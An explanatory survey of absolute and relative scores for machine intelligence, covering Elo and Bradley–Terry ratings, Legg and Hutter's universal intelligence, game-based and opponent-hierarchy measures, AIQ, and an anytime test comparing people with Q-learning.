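# Absolute and relative measures of machine intelligence, for agents tested alone and together

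## What makes a score absolute or relative

An absolute score depends only on the system and the test, so it stays the same when other systems join the comparison, leave it or improve. A relative score also depends on which other systems took part. The share of problems a program solves in a mathematics exam is absolute, while a chess rating is relative because it summarises results against particular opponents. The difference matters most when researchers test systems together in games, negotiations or joint work, because systems that met different opponents or partners may not have comparable scores.

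Much of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards. An agent is whatever takes the test, usually a program, though some proposals also allow for people and animals. The environment is the world in which the agent acts. At each step it sends the agent an observation, receives an action and gives a numerical reward. One run of this exchange is an episode. *On the influence of intelligence in (social) intelligence testing environments* (Insa-Cabrera, Benacloch-Ayuso and Hernández-Orallo, 2012) defines the score for an episode as the average reward per step, and a test as a set of episodes in different environments. Chess fits this scheme, with the position as the observation and the move as the action, except that the only reward comes at the end: 1 for a win, a half for a draw and 0 for a loss.

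An agent's score is relative if replacing one of the other agents with a different one, while keeping everything else the same, can change that score. Otherwise, it is absolute. The score of an agent alone in a maze is absolute because there are no other agents to replace. A chess player's win rate is relative because it changes when a grandmaster replaces a beginner as the opponent.

A score can depend on other agents even when each agent is tested alone. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how an AI model's developers combined its results on many benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks that each model attempts alone. They rescaled every raw score so that a lower reference score became 0 and an upper one became 1. During development, they updated the upper reference with stronger models. For example, with references at 20 and 80, a raw score of 60 becomes 0.67. If a stronger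 model raises the upper reference to 100, the same raw score becomes 0.5. The developers therefore treat their aggregate scores as directly comparable only under the same set of references.

Other agents can therefore affect an agent's score by acting in the environment or by serving as a comparison when the score is calculated. Here, "pool" means all the agents that an evaluated agent meets or is compared with. "Line-up" means the particular agents that fill the places in one run.

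An absolute score is harder to define when the environment contains other agents, because they also determine how hard the test is. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues describe the problem as circular, because knowing how difficult a game is requires knowing how intelligent the opponent is, and intelligence is what the test was supposed to measure. They argue that picking opponents at random would make it possible to compare two agents but would not produce a universal scale.

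### The same distinction in tests of people

Educational testers have distinguished absolute from relative measures since the early 1960s, well before work on universal intelligence, a formal definition covered in the next section, made the distinction explicit for machines. Fulcher and Svalberg (2013), in *Limited aspects of reality*, quote the psychologist Robert Glaser, who wrote in 1963 that criterion-referenced measures depend on "an absolute standard of quality" and norm-referenced ones on "a relative standard". In a paper with Klaus the year before, Glaser used machinists as an example. One can list the tasks that an apprentice, a journeyman and a master must each be able to do, and then place a machinist at one of these levels without comparing them with other machinists. A percentile, by contrast, is relative. A pupil at the 90th percentile of an aptitude test, in an example from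 New Learning Online's *Popham on the Types of Test*, did better than 90% of the norm group, the earlier test-takers who serve as the comparison.

Fulcher and Svalberg point out that Glaser used "criterion" to mean performance of real tasks, and that testers only later began using the word for a pass mark. A norm-referenced test with a pass mark is still norm-referenced. Likewise, "a rating above 2000" on an AI leaderboard depends on whatever the rating depends on, even though it sounds like a fixed standard.

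The parallel with human testing is limited, because an opponent in a game changes which skills the candidate needs. A norm group takes the exam beforehand and never interacts with the candidate.

### Three properties that often travel together

People who call a score "absolute" may have any of three things in mind. The definition used here requires only the first of them.

- **Independence from the pool.** The number does not move when other agents change.
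- **A fixed zero and unit.** A score of 0, and a difference of 10 points, mean the same thing in every report of the score.
- **A stable order.** If one system ranks above another in one company, it does so in any other.

If scores do not depend on the pool, their order is stable. The order can also be stable when the scores do depend on the pool. For example, two pupils' percentiles change with the norm group, but the pupil with fewer correct answers never gets the higher percentile. A win rate has a fixed zero and unit, since 0% always means losing every game, but it still depends on the opponents. A score can also be independent of the pool without having a unit that carries over to other tests. Scores of 70% on an easy exam and 70% on a hard one are both absolute, but they are different achievements.

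Beam-style rescaling keeps models in the same order on any one benchmark, because it adjusts all the scores there in the same way. When scores are averaged over several benchmarks, however, the order can depend on the reference scores. Suppose model X scores 60 and 30 on two benchmarks, while model Y scores 40 and 45. With lower references of 0 and upper references of 100 and 50, Y leads by 0.65 to 0.60. If the second upper reference is raised to 100, X leads by 0.45 to 0.425, even though both models' answers are the same.

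Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* that zeros and units are conventions in any field, giving the metre and temperature as examples. The reference point does need to be stable, and they consider a population of AI models a poor one because progress makes it so volatile. They propose the world's human population instead. On their scale the level of a task is $-\log_B p$, where $p$ is the share of all people who would succeed at it. If the base $B$ is 10, one person in ten can do a level-1 task and one in a hundred a level-2 task. This scale is norm-referenced with respect to people, but new AI models cannot shift it. Its weakness is that nobody has measured $p$ on a sample of the whole world, so the researchers have a language model extrapolate it from the groups who did take the tests.

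### How a change of company reverses a ranking

An agent's score can depend on which opponents it faces. For example, agent A might be very good at beating weak opponents but poor against strong ones, while agent B performs more evenly.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate against a weak opponent | 95% | 75% |
| Win rate against a strong opponent | 20% | 45% |
| Average over three weak and one strong | 76.25% | 67.5% |
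| Average over one weak and three strong | 38.75% | 52.5% |

A leads by almost nine points in the first pool and B leads by almost fourteen in the second, although neither agent has changed. B leads whenever strong opponents make up more than four ninths (about 44%) of the pool.

The example only supports claims about a specific opponent, namely that A is better against the weak one and B is better against the strong one. More games would not settle which agent is better overall, since these percentages already contain no sampling error. Agreeing on one pool of opponents would make the results repeatable, but the winner would still depend on the mix chosen.

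### The Elo rating

The usual way to turn match results into a single number is the Elo rating, after Arpad Elo, a Hungarian-American physicist and chess master. The US Chess Federation adopted it in 1960 and the World Chess Federation in 1970. If agent A has rating $R_A$ and agent B has rating $R_B$, the expected score of A is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

where a win counts 1 and a draw a half. Take a gap of 200 points in A's favour. The exponent is $-200/400 = -0.5$, and $10^{-0.5}$ is about 0.316, so $E_A = 1/1.316$, or about 76%. A gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one, about 91%.

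After each chess game, a player's rating changes by $K(S_A - E_A)$, where $S_A$ is the actual result and the constant $K$ scales the change. With $K = 32$, the favourite in the 200-point example gains about 8 points for a win and loses about 24 for a defeat.

Underneath lies an older statistical model. Coyette, Modera and colleagues (2026), in *On rankings in multiplayer games*, trace it to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo in 1929; it carries the names of Bradley and Terry, who rediscovered it in 1952. The Bradley–Terry model gives each agent a positive strength $\gamma$ and sets the probability that A beats B at

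$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{\gamma_A}{\gamma_A + \gamma_B}$$

Dividing top and bottom by $\gamma_A$ gives $1/(1 + \gamma_B/\gamma_A)$. If each rating is defined as $R = 400 \log_{10} \gamma$, the ratio $\gamma_B/\gamma_A$ becomes $10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}$, and the result is Elo's formula. In practice, the methods differ in how they fit the ratings. Elo's method updates them after each game, which suits human players, whose skill changes over time. Versions of AI models stay fixed, so evaluators often fit all the strengths at once to the whole record of matches.

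Only the difference $R_B - R_A$ appears in the formula, so adding 1,000 points to every rating changes no prediction. Match results therefore cannot determine where zero lies, and somebody has to choose an anchor, a reference point that fixes the scale's position. *ArtifactArena* (2026), a tournament of simulated robots designed by language models, sets the mean rating to 1000. In *Schedule, Rank, Profile*, Plomecka, Yan and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind and Kaggle rate language models across ten games. Within a single release, they set the weakest model's rating to 0. Across releases, they instead hold constant the average rating of a group of unchanged models.

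An anchor fixes the zero point of the scale, but ratings still depend on the pool. In the table, agent A's results put the strong opponent about 750 Elo points above the weak one, while agent B's put it only about 225 points above, so no single set of ratings can fit both. If A and B play the same opponents equally often, and not each other, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks them by their total wins, so their ratings swap places exactly as their win rates did. The model assumes that one number per agent is enough, and this fails even more visibly when results form a cycle. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (2025) cites a study in which the model fitted the results of about 200 chess programs poorly.

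The DeepMind and Kaggle ratings show how large the effect can be in practice. Between two releases, the pool grew from 23 models to 39, and eight of the original models re-entered with new supporting software. The other fifteen were unchanged, and Plomecka and colleagues held their mean rating fixed, so a shift in the scale's zero point cannot explain the changes. GPT-5.5 still fell from 310.6 to 283.6. GPT-5.6 Sol went from 12 points above Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview to 6 points below it, though the uncertainty intervals overlap in both releases and the swap may be noise. The reversal between o3 and Grok 4.5 is firmer, because o3 went from 3 points behind to 17 ahead and their intervals no longer overlapped. These were the only two reversals among 105 pairs of unchanged models, which is a good record for a relative score and means the order was much more stable than the ratings.

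A model's rating also depends on how its matches are scheduled. In a simulation, Plomecka and colleagues removed each model and re-entered it under a schedule that concentrated its games on opponents with similar ratings. The top three models ended 61 to 71 points below their actual ratings. The researchers traced the gap to the schedule and ruled out sampling noise. A model's strength differs from game to game, and a single rating combines those strengths in a way that depends on how many matches of each kind the model has played.

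One remedy is a reference population, a frozen set of agents that every newcomer plays. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?*, built one from 1,920 programs that people had written for twelve games in a Tsinghua University competition. AI models write new programs to play against the archived ones, whose ratings stay fixed. A newcomer's score therefore behaves like an absolute one, because the opponents are in effect part of the test. But the score still means little outside its own pool. The program that GLM-5.3 wrote for *Rollman* ranked first with a rating of 581, while its program for *LOTA* ranked 22nd with 2,147.

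Elo's formula covers two sides, but many of the games that researchers now use have more. *TrueSkill(TM)*, by Herbrich, Minka and Graepel, generalises Elo to any number of competitors, tracks the uncertainty of each rating, and can infer individual skill from team results. The Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry to games that end in a finishing order. An agent's chance of coming first is its strength divided by the total strength of all the players, and the same rule then fills each later place from those who remain. *Agent Island* (2026), a benchmark of multi-player games among language models, uses only the first-place rule. Under that rule, an agent of strength 4 wins two-thirds of its games against two opponents of strength 1, but fewer than half if another agent of strength 4 replaces one of them.

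## Universal intelligence and its version for games

Universal intelligence, which Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), scores an agent on environments alone, so the score doesn't depend on a pool of other agents. It sums the agent's expected reward in every environment a computer could simulate, giving simpler environments more weight. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, but several later proposals for testing machines start from it, including some that use games with opponents.

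### The formula term by term

Legg and Hutter began with an informal definition, that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then wrote it as a sum:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} V_\mu^\pi$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent, $\mu$ is an environment and $E$ is the set of all computable environments. An environment may involve chance, as long as a computer can work out the probabilities.

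The term $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward the agent can expect in environment $\mu$. Legg and Hutter require that this total never exceed 1. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show. Suppose a correct guess earns a reward of 1/2 in the first round, 1/4 in the second, 1/8 in the third and so on, which keeps the total within the limit. With fair coins, an agent that always guesses "one head" is right half the time, so its $V$ is 0.5. An agent that always guesses "two heads" gets 0.25.

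The more usual way to keep the total finite is to shrink rewards by a constant factor at each step. Legg and Hutter rejected this because the factor determines how far ahead an agent needs to look. A factor of 0.95 gives a horizon of about 20 steps, and some tasks need longer plans.

$K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, while a long random string has no description much shorter than itself. The program's length depends on which computer runs it, so Legg and Hutter fix a reference machine, a universal computer that serves here as a kind of programming language.

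The weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$ halves with every extra bit of $K(\mu)$. The weights must be unequal, because equal positive weights on infinitely many environments would not have a finite sum. Legg and Hutter justify this weighting by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10, although the polynomial $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ also fits and gives 58. The right answer on an intelligence test is 10, and Legg and Hutter want their measure, on average, to reward the same preference for simple explanations. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the link they draw between intelligence and performance in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the weights.

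In an example with only three environments, whose complexities are 2, 3 and 5 bits, the weights are 1/4, 1/8 and 1/32.

| Environment | K | Weight | Reward of A | A's contribution | Reward of B | B's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.225 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| Second | 3 | 0.125 | 0.4 | 0.050 | 0.8 | 0.100 |
| Third | 5 | 0.03125 | 0.8 | 0.025 | 1.0 | 0.031 |
| Universal intelligence | | | | 0.300 | | 0.256 |

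Agent B does better in two of the three environments and has the higher plain average (0.77 against 0.70). Agent A still gets the higher score because it does better in the simplest environment.

The same weighting explains why Legg and Hutter give a very low score to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue earned high rewards in one fairly complex environment and could do nothing in the rest. Legg and Hutter rank it below a basic learner that keeps a table of which action has earned the most reward after each observation, chooses that action 90% of the time and acts at random otherwise. The learner would lose every game of chess but would pick up simple regularities in almost any environment.

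### What the score still depends on

The formula contains no term for any other agent, so the scores of A and B would stay at 0.300 and 0.256 even if somebody built a better program. Legg and Hutter consider this a merit of the measure because it lets researchers compare agents directly on one scale.

However, the scores depend on the reference machine. On another machine, the third environment might have the 2-bit program and the first the 5-bit one. A would then score 0.278 and B 0.366, reversing their order even though both agents behave as before.

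A theorem limits how much $K$ can change when the universal machine changes. Any universal machine can run another machine's programs if it first receives a translator, so each complexity changes by at most the length of the translator. This constant hardly matters for a long string, but the intelligence formula uses it in an exponent, so a translator of 100 bits allows each weight to change by a factor of up to $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that a new machine could change how agents compare, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machine was simple.

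Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that scores can take almost any value unless the choice of machine is restricted. They used a version of the measure with discounted rewards and a slightly larger set of environments. In one construction, a single environment has 99.9% of the weight, and the agent's first action there determines whether it receives a reward of 1 forever or 0 forever. That action alone puts the agent's score above 0.999 or below 0.001, whatever the agent can do in other environments.

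Leike and Hutter's main results concern AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises expected reward under a given set of weights and so has the highest possible score by construction. They showed that if AIXI uses one machine and the examiner another, its score can be arbitrarily close to the minimum. They also showed that for any computable policy, even "do nothing", and any margin, some machine puts the policy's score within that margin of the maximum. The proof works by giving great weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the favoured policy and gives no further reward once the agent deviates.

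Leike and Hutter call these machines unnatural, but it is hard to write a rule that excludes them. They report that an earlier attempt to identify natural machines failed. Another idea is to accept only machines with short translators to and from some standard machine, but somebody has to choose the standard, and a short translator doesn't guarantee good behaviour. One of their machines keeps AIXI on a prescribed policy unless the expected reward falls below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.001, that machine needs only about 10 extra bits to run the original machine's programs.

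The problem can arise without an adversary. In *Measuring universal intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe estimate that about 16 environments, with complexities of 4 bits or less, carry about 95% of the weight. On many machines, these include environments that always return the same observation and reward, which cannot distinguish between any two agents. The score therefore depends mostly on a few very short programs, which would be different on another machine. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe mention Bill Hibbard's proposal to leave out every environment below some minimum complexity, but object that the cut-off would be hard to choose and that a test without easy environments could not measure weak agents.

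Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a "relative theory", meaning relative to the choice of machine. An agent's score is still absolute in the sense used here, because once the machine is fixed, the score doesn't depend on other agents. But two laboratories that choose different machines may disagree about which of two agents is more intelligent without either being wrong.

### Why intelligent opponents hardly count

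A chess environment has to supply the opponent's moves as well as the rules, so the opponent's program is part of $\mu$ and its length counts towards $K$. Chess against a random mover and chess against a strong engine are therefore different environments with very different weights.

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe remark that some extremely complex environments could contain life, and a few of those even "intelligent beings", but that the chance of drawing one at random is almost zero. For example, an opponent whose program takes up one kilobyte, or 8,192 bits, divides the environment's weight by $2^{8192}$, a number with 2,467 digits. The weights of the many possible intelligent opponents add up, but their total is still small if such programs are rare among programs of any given length. In *Extended subdomains*, Alexander explicitly assumes this rarity and considers it plausible for ordinary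 programming languages.

The remark applies best to opponents and partners whose competence comes from experience, such as people or trained neural networks. A language model with a billion parameters of 16 bits each would add 16 billion bits to the description of the environment if it could not be compressed. A program that plays perfect chess by searching every possible continuation is short, and $K$ ignores the fact that it would take longer than the age of the universe to make a move. Perfect opponents in games with simple rules therefore have more weight than practical engines with large stores of chess knowledge.

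An agent could thus be hopeless at dealing with other intelligent agents and still have almost the same universal intelligence. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe consider this a serious omission, because natural intelligence evolved among competitors, predators and companions. They cite a study in which children and chimpanzees had similar skills with physical objects but the children were better at social tasks. They conclude that testers must deliberately put other agents into the environments. They suggest, as one option, testing many agents alone first and then placing agents of similar measured intelligence together.

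Alexander argues that the problem affects any benchmark built from simple test cases. The computer-controlled characters in an Atari game follow short scripts, and replacing one with an intelligent agent would make the character far more complex than the game. His solution is to let the environment run a copy of the agent under test. For example, "play *Super Breakout* with a copy of yourself as partner" takes little more code than the game itself, but the partner is as intelligent as the agent. In another example, the agent plays rock-paper-scissors against a copy of itself that trains twice after each move, which takes only 10 to 20 lines of code.

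Scores from such tests are absolute, since no third party can affect them, but they are hard to compare because each agent meets a different opponent. In a symmetric game of pure competition, an agent that plays an identical copy can expect to win as often as it loses, whatever its skill. Alexander's method can tell agents apart only if the copy has had different training or if the two can gain by cooperating. He anticipates the objection that playing oneself is not really social, and replies that a copy with a different history may behave quite differently. The method also requires a copy of the agent, so it cannot be used to test people.

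### A computable version for games

*Measuring Intelligence through Games* (Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber, 2011) tries to make universal intelligence practical by restricting it to games. The paper identifies two obstacles to using the original measure. No algorithm can compute $K$, and the formula ignores how long the agent takes to choose its actions. Two agents that would choose the same actions get the same score, even if one would need forever to choose them. Games have short rules, their scores are natural rewards, and thousands of them already exist.

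They replaced Kolmogorov complexity with a quantity that a computer can work out:

$$K(\mu) = l(\mu) + \log \tau(\mu)$$

Here $l(\mu)$ is the length of the game's code, which need not be the shortest possible, and $\tau(\mu)$ is the expected computing time for one episode, measured with an agent that acts at random because some games run slower when the player does more. With logarithms to base 2, a game with 200 bits of code has a complexity of 210 if it takes about a thousand computing steps, and 220 if it takes about a million. Doubling the running time adds only as much complexity as one more bit of code.

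This is a mild penalty for slow programs. Claude Shannon estimated that there are about $10^{120}$ possible games of chess, and an opponent that examined all of them would add roughly 400 bits for time. That is less than the roughly 8,000 bits that a kilobyte of chess knowledge would add, although no tester could run such an opponent.

The code also has to be in some language, and choosing one raises the same problem as choosing a reference machine. Schaul and colleagues note that the rules of noughts and crosses take two pages in the language of Stanford's General Game Playing competition but six lines in Ludi, a language made for board games. The game would therefore have a far higher weight in a test written in Ludi. Each language also favours some kinds of game, so a random sample from one might consist mostly of board games and a sample from another mostly of variants of *Pac-Man*.

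Their second change separates learning from evaluation. The agent has a fixed amount of time for each game and chooses when to switch from the learning phase to the evaluation phase. It cannot switch back, and only rewards from the evaluation phase count. The game restarts at the switch, so an agent cannot wait for a winning position before starting its evaluation. The score is the average over completed episodes, and an agent that never switches gets zero.

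An example from Legg and Hutter shows the benefit of the two-phase rule. One agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per step. Another explores for 80 steps, earning 0.2 on average, and then knows how to earn 1.0 every time. Over the first 100 steps, the explorer averages only 0.36. Under the two-phase rule, it can explore during the learning phase and then score 1.0, ahead of the other agent's 0.9. Schaul and colleagues point out that if testers instead rewarded improvement from early to late episodes, an agent could gain by playing badly on purpose at the start. They also use an average instead of a total, because a total would favour agents that rush through many games at random.

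The third change replaces the infinite sum with a sample:

$$\hat{\Upsilon}(\pi) = \frac{1}{|\hat{E}|} \sum_{\mu \in \hat{E}} V_{\mu,T}(\pi)$$

The tester draws a set of games $\hat{E}$, choosing each game with probability proportional to $2^{-K(\mu)}$, and averages the agent's scores under the time limit $T$. The weights no longer appear in the formula because simple games are already more likely to be drawn. The tester can stop at any time, but more games give a more accurate estimate. For example, if an agent's scores vary from game to game with a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard error is 0.03 after 100 games and 0.003 after 10,000. Schaul and colleagues advise giving two agents the same games when time is short, so that neither benefits from drawing easier ones.

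Many randomly drawn games will be trivial or impossible. Schaul and colleagues answer that all reasonable agents will do equally well on those, so the interesting games will decide the ranking. They are right about the order, but averaging in the other games makes the differences between agents' scores small. If only one game in a hundred distinguishes two agents, even a large gap in ability moves the average by less than 0.01, and the tester needs a very large sample to detect it. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, also built a test from the original definition, using randomly generated programs as environments. Pereyda and Holder (2025), in *The Artificial Intelligence Quotient (AIQ)*, object that such sampling is very unlikely to produce a complex environment and becomes impractical at larger scales.

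### One player, several players and the fixed adversary

Schaul and colleagues use the terms "absolute" and "relative" for measures of what they call general game intelligence. The measure is absolute when a game connects to a single agent and relative when it has more players, typically two. Organisers can use the relative measure to build a ladder, a ranking such as Elo in which agents rise by beating each other. Schaul and colleagues think the relative measure may describe an agent's abilities more richly, but is "not quite as objective".

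Both parts of that judgement are reasonable, although the match results are richer than the ladder itself. An Elo rating is a single number, just like the absolute score, while the match results show how the agent fares against opponents of different styles and strengths. A ladder can also keep getting harder as better agents join, whereas a fixed set of one-player games may become too easy. The ladder is less objective because an agent's rating depends on which other agents are in the pool.

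They also describe a way to include an opponent in the absolute measure. If a game comes with a fixed adversary, such as Deep Blue, the tester treats it as part of the environment, and the adversary's code length and computing time count towards the game's complexity. The score is then absolute because every agent meets the same opponent and no other entrant can affect the result.

The weights make this device much less useful than it sounds. Every extra 100 bits of opponent code, about twelve characters of text, divides the game's weight by $2^{100}$. Suppose a game has two versions, one against a random mover and one against a tactician, an opponent that uses simple tactics and needs 100 more bits of code. Agent P always beats the random mover and always loses to the tactician. Agent Q always beats the tactician but loses to the random mover once in a million games. P receives the higher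 score, because its tiny advantage against the random mover outweighs Q's perfect record against the better opponent. A test that samples games by weight would, in practice, never include the tactician.

An opponent's complexity is only a rough guide to its strength. Schaul and colleagues say that counting the opponent's code automatically makes games with stronger opponents more complex. But an opponent that plays from a long table of bad moves is complex and easy to beat, and a short program can play unbeatably by exhaustive search. Length and running time measure what it takes to specify and run an opponent, not how well it plays.

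Another difficulty is that an agent can learn the faults of one particular opponent. If the adversary always makes the same reply in the same position, an agent that stumbles on one winning sequence of moves can repeat it in every game. The two-phase rule makes this easier, because the agent can lose a thousand games in the learning phase without penalty, find one winning line and replay it throughout the evaluation phase. It would score 100% against Deep Blue while hardly knowing how to play chess. Even strong adversaries can have this weakness. Pereyda and Holder cite OpenAI Five, which played the team game *Dota* at a superhuman level but lost to very simple tricks once the wider community of players could play against it.

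Schaul and colleagues expect games with other players to require an agent to model and predict those players, so learning an opponent's habits is in a sense a social skill. But because a fixed adversary never adapts to the agent, the test cannot show whether the agent can cope with an opponent that is also learning about it, or whether what it has learned would help against other opponents.

A tester can reduce both problems by using many fixed opponents, such as the archived Tsinghua competition programs, and weighting them equally regardless of code length. The choice of opponents then plays the role that code length had in the formula, and the theory has no guidance on how to choose them.

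### Hibbard's hierarchy of opponents

Hibbard's 2011 measure also scores an agent against opponents without making the score depend on a pool. In each round of the game, an opponent called an evader produces a 0 or a 1, and the agent tries to predict it. An evader that alternates between 0 and 1 is easy to predict, while one that performs a long calculation before each bit may be much harder. Hibbard arranged the evaders in levels of increasing difficulty, and an agent's score is the highest level at which it learns to predict every evader.

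*Measuring Intelligence and Growth Rate* (2021) separates two ideas in this proposal. The more general one is to measure an agent by how fast the running times of the competitors it defeats can grow. For example, an evader might need $n^2$ steps to produce its $n$th bit, or $2^n$. The other idea is Hibbard's method of sorting such growth rates into numbered levels, which the paper describes as somewhat arbitrary. The resulting measure depends on the choice of method, much as universal intelligence depends on the choice of reference machine.

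The levels are mathematical sets fixed before anyone builds an agent, so a new competitor cannot change anyone's score. The measure also avoids the two weaknesses of the fixed adversary. Beating harder opponents raises an agent's score, instead of counting for less and less in an average. An agent gains nothing by exploiting one evader's faults, because it must also beat all the others at that level.

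Every computable agent's score has an upper limit, because an evader can simulate the agent, see which bit it is about to predict and produce the other one. This takes slightly more computing time than the agent itself uses, so the evader belongs to some level of the hierarchy, and the agent can never master that level. The score therefore depends heavily on computing time. No finite series of matches can establish the score, because each level has infinitely many evaders and a single failure counts as much as a thousand. The measure also covers only one kind of social situation, in which one side tries to predict and the other tries to escape prediction, so it leaves out cooperation between partners.

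### General Video Game AI

The General Video Game AI competition, which started in 2014, put the idea of testing on unseen games into practice. Entrants submitted programs without knowing which games the organisers would use. The organisers wrote those games in a video game description language.

In the one-player planning track, each program's raw results were absolute. The organisers ranked the programs on each game by number of victories, then by points and then by time taken. They awarded competition points as in Formula 1, with 25 for first place, 18 for second, 15 for third and so on down to 1 for tenth. The program with the most competition points across all the games won.

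This last step made the final scores relative, even though no program ever played against another. Suppose that programs A and B each win one game and come second in the other, so that both have 43 points. A new program then finishes between them in the game that A won and behind both in the other. B drops to third place in the first game and to 40 points overall, while A stays on 43, although neither has played any differently.

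The two-player track followed in 2016. Its scores were relative from the start because the programs played each other. It rated them with Glicko-2, a method similar to Elo's that also tracks how uncertain each rating is.

Schaul and colleagues had tied the type of measure to the number of players, but in this competition the way of combining results mattered just as much. Pereyda and Holder raise another objection to benchmarks of this type, including General Video Game AI. They say these benchmarks use only one kind of problem and often weight their tests equally or by subjective judgement. A developer can then gain more by concentrating on a few key tests than by building a system that handles varied ones.

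### AIQ

Pereyda and Holder's Artificial Intelligence Quotient (AIQ) is a recent attempt to weight tests in a principled way. It is unrelated to Legg and Veness's test, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient. Pereyda and Holder use existing tests rather than randomly generated environments, and measure how complex each test is and how much it differs from the others.

They define the complexity of a test by what it takes to solve it:

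$$C(\mu) = \int_0^1 \text{MDL}\left(\pi_{\min}^{V,\mu}\right) dV$$

The term $\pi_{\min}^{V,\mu}$ stands for the smallest system that can reach performance $V$ on the test, and MDL (minimum description length) is the length of its shortest description. The integral averages this length over all levels of performance from 0 to 1. Legg and Hutter deliberately measured the complexity of the environment instead of the solution. They gave the example of an intricate environment that gives full reward whatever the agent does. It is complex by their measure, but its complexity under AIQ is close to zero because a program that does nothing solves it.

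More complex environments count for less in universal intelligence, whereas under AIQ an agent receives more credit for doing equally well on a more complex test.

Pereyda and Holder represent each test as a point in an "intelligence space". The point's distance from the origin shows the test's complexity, and its direction shows how the test differs from others. The points enclose a shape. Marks an agent loses on a test shrink the shape, and the remaining volume is the agent's AIQ. In a simplified example, two completely dissimilar tests with complexities 3 and 4 form a triangle of area 6 with the origin. An agent that gets half marks on the first and full marks on the second keeps an area of 3. Adding a near-copy of either test would hardly enlarge the triangle, so a developer gains little by adding versions of the same task, whereas a plain average would count each copy in full.

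AIQ is absolute for a given set of tests, since an agent's volume does not depend on other systems. It still needs a convention for estimating complexity, because nobody can compute the shortest description of the smallest successful system. Pereyda and Holder use a baseline learning system and a fixed method of reducing its size. They warn that an unsuitable baseline could make the results highly inaccurate. Using the same type of baseline for every test should at least make the complexities consistent within one set.

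So far they have applied the method to simple domains whose structure is well understood, and they describe their test suite as a proof of concept. They leave large AI systems and tasks that combine text with images to future work. They define a test as a set of questions with a function that scores one system's responses, so an opponent or partner can appear only as part of the test, like the fixed adversary in Schaul and colleagues' work.

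## The same agents tested alone, in competition and in teams

In 2012, researchers at the Universitat Politècnica de València gave six simple programs a test designed for a single agent, then put them together in the same kind of environment. Because the environments hardly changed, the experiment shows how other agents affect a score. The test came from an attempt to turn universal intelligence into something that people and machines could take.

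### The anytime test

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe wanted a test for any subject, biological or artificial, at any level of intelligence and any speed. They called it an "anytime" test because the examiner could stop it at any moment and have an estimate of the subject's intelligence, which would improve the longer the test ran. They wanted an absolute score because they were dissatisfied with contests between AI systems, where even the results of two successive editions of the same contest are not comparable.

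Drawing environments at random with the weights $2^{-K}$ would not have produced a useful test because, as Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues point out in *The ANYNT Project Intelligence Test Λone*, an environment with a complexity of one bit would come up in half of all draws. The designers also had to exclude environments in which every agent earns the same reward. They required the agent's actions to have some effect on its rewards at every point, so that it could never get stuck in a dead end.

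They also required "balance", meaning that rewards range from −1 to 1 and an agent acting at random averages 0. This excludes environments that give every agent high rewards or every agent low ones. It also ensures that a score of 0 always means the agent did no better than chance.

The environments consist of cells, and each action moves the agent to another cell or leaves it where it is. The links between cells are random, so the same action might lead from cell 1 to cell 4 and from cell 4 to cell 2. The designers avoided a square grid because people and many animals have an inborn sense of direction, and because programmers could build knowledge of geometry into their agents.

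Two special agents, Good and Evil, move through the cells by repeating a fixed sequence of actions. Good leaves a positive reward in each cell it visits and Evil leaves a negative one. An agent that enters a cell collects the reward there, which then disappears. Uncollected rewards lose half their value at every step, so Good and Evil leave fading trails. For example, a reward of 1 is worth 0.5 after one step and 0.25 after two.

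Good and Evil follow the same sequence and differ only in the sign of their rewards. A random agent therefore gains as much from one as it loses to the other, which makes the environment balanced. An agent's score is its average reward per step. In the basic version, Good and Evil do not react to the agent under test, so this is a test for one agent even though three are moving.

### People against Q-learning

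*Comparing humans and AI agents* (Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues, 2011) used a simplified version of the test to compare people with Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Q-learning keeps a table of estimates of how much reward will follow each action in each situation, and corrects each estimate after trying the action in that situation. In this test, a situation was a full description of what each cell contained.

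The researchers generated 20 tests of seven exercises each. Within a test, the exercises grew from 3 cells and 20 steps to 9 cells and 80 steps, for a total of 350 steps. They gave each test to one person and ran Q-learning on it once. The 20 people were PhD students, researchers and teaching staff aged 20 to 50. These participants clicked on coloured squares and had to work out which neutral symbol stood for Good and which for Evil.

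Q-learning averaged 0.259 and the people averaged 0.237, a difference that was not statistically significant (P = 0.506). Only 20 people were tested, but the published statistics imply a 95% confidence interval for Q-learning's lead of roughly −0.05 to 0.09, so any human advantage on this test was probably small.

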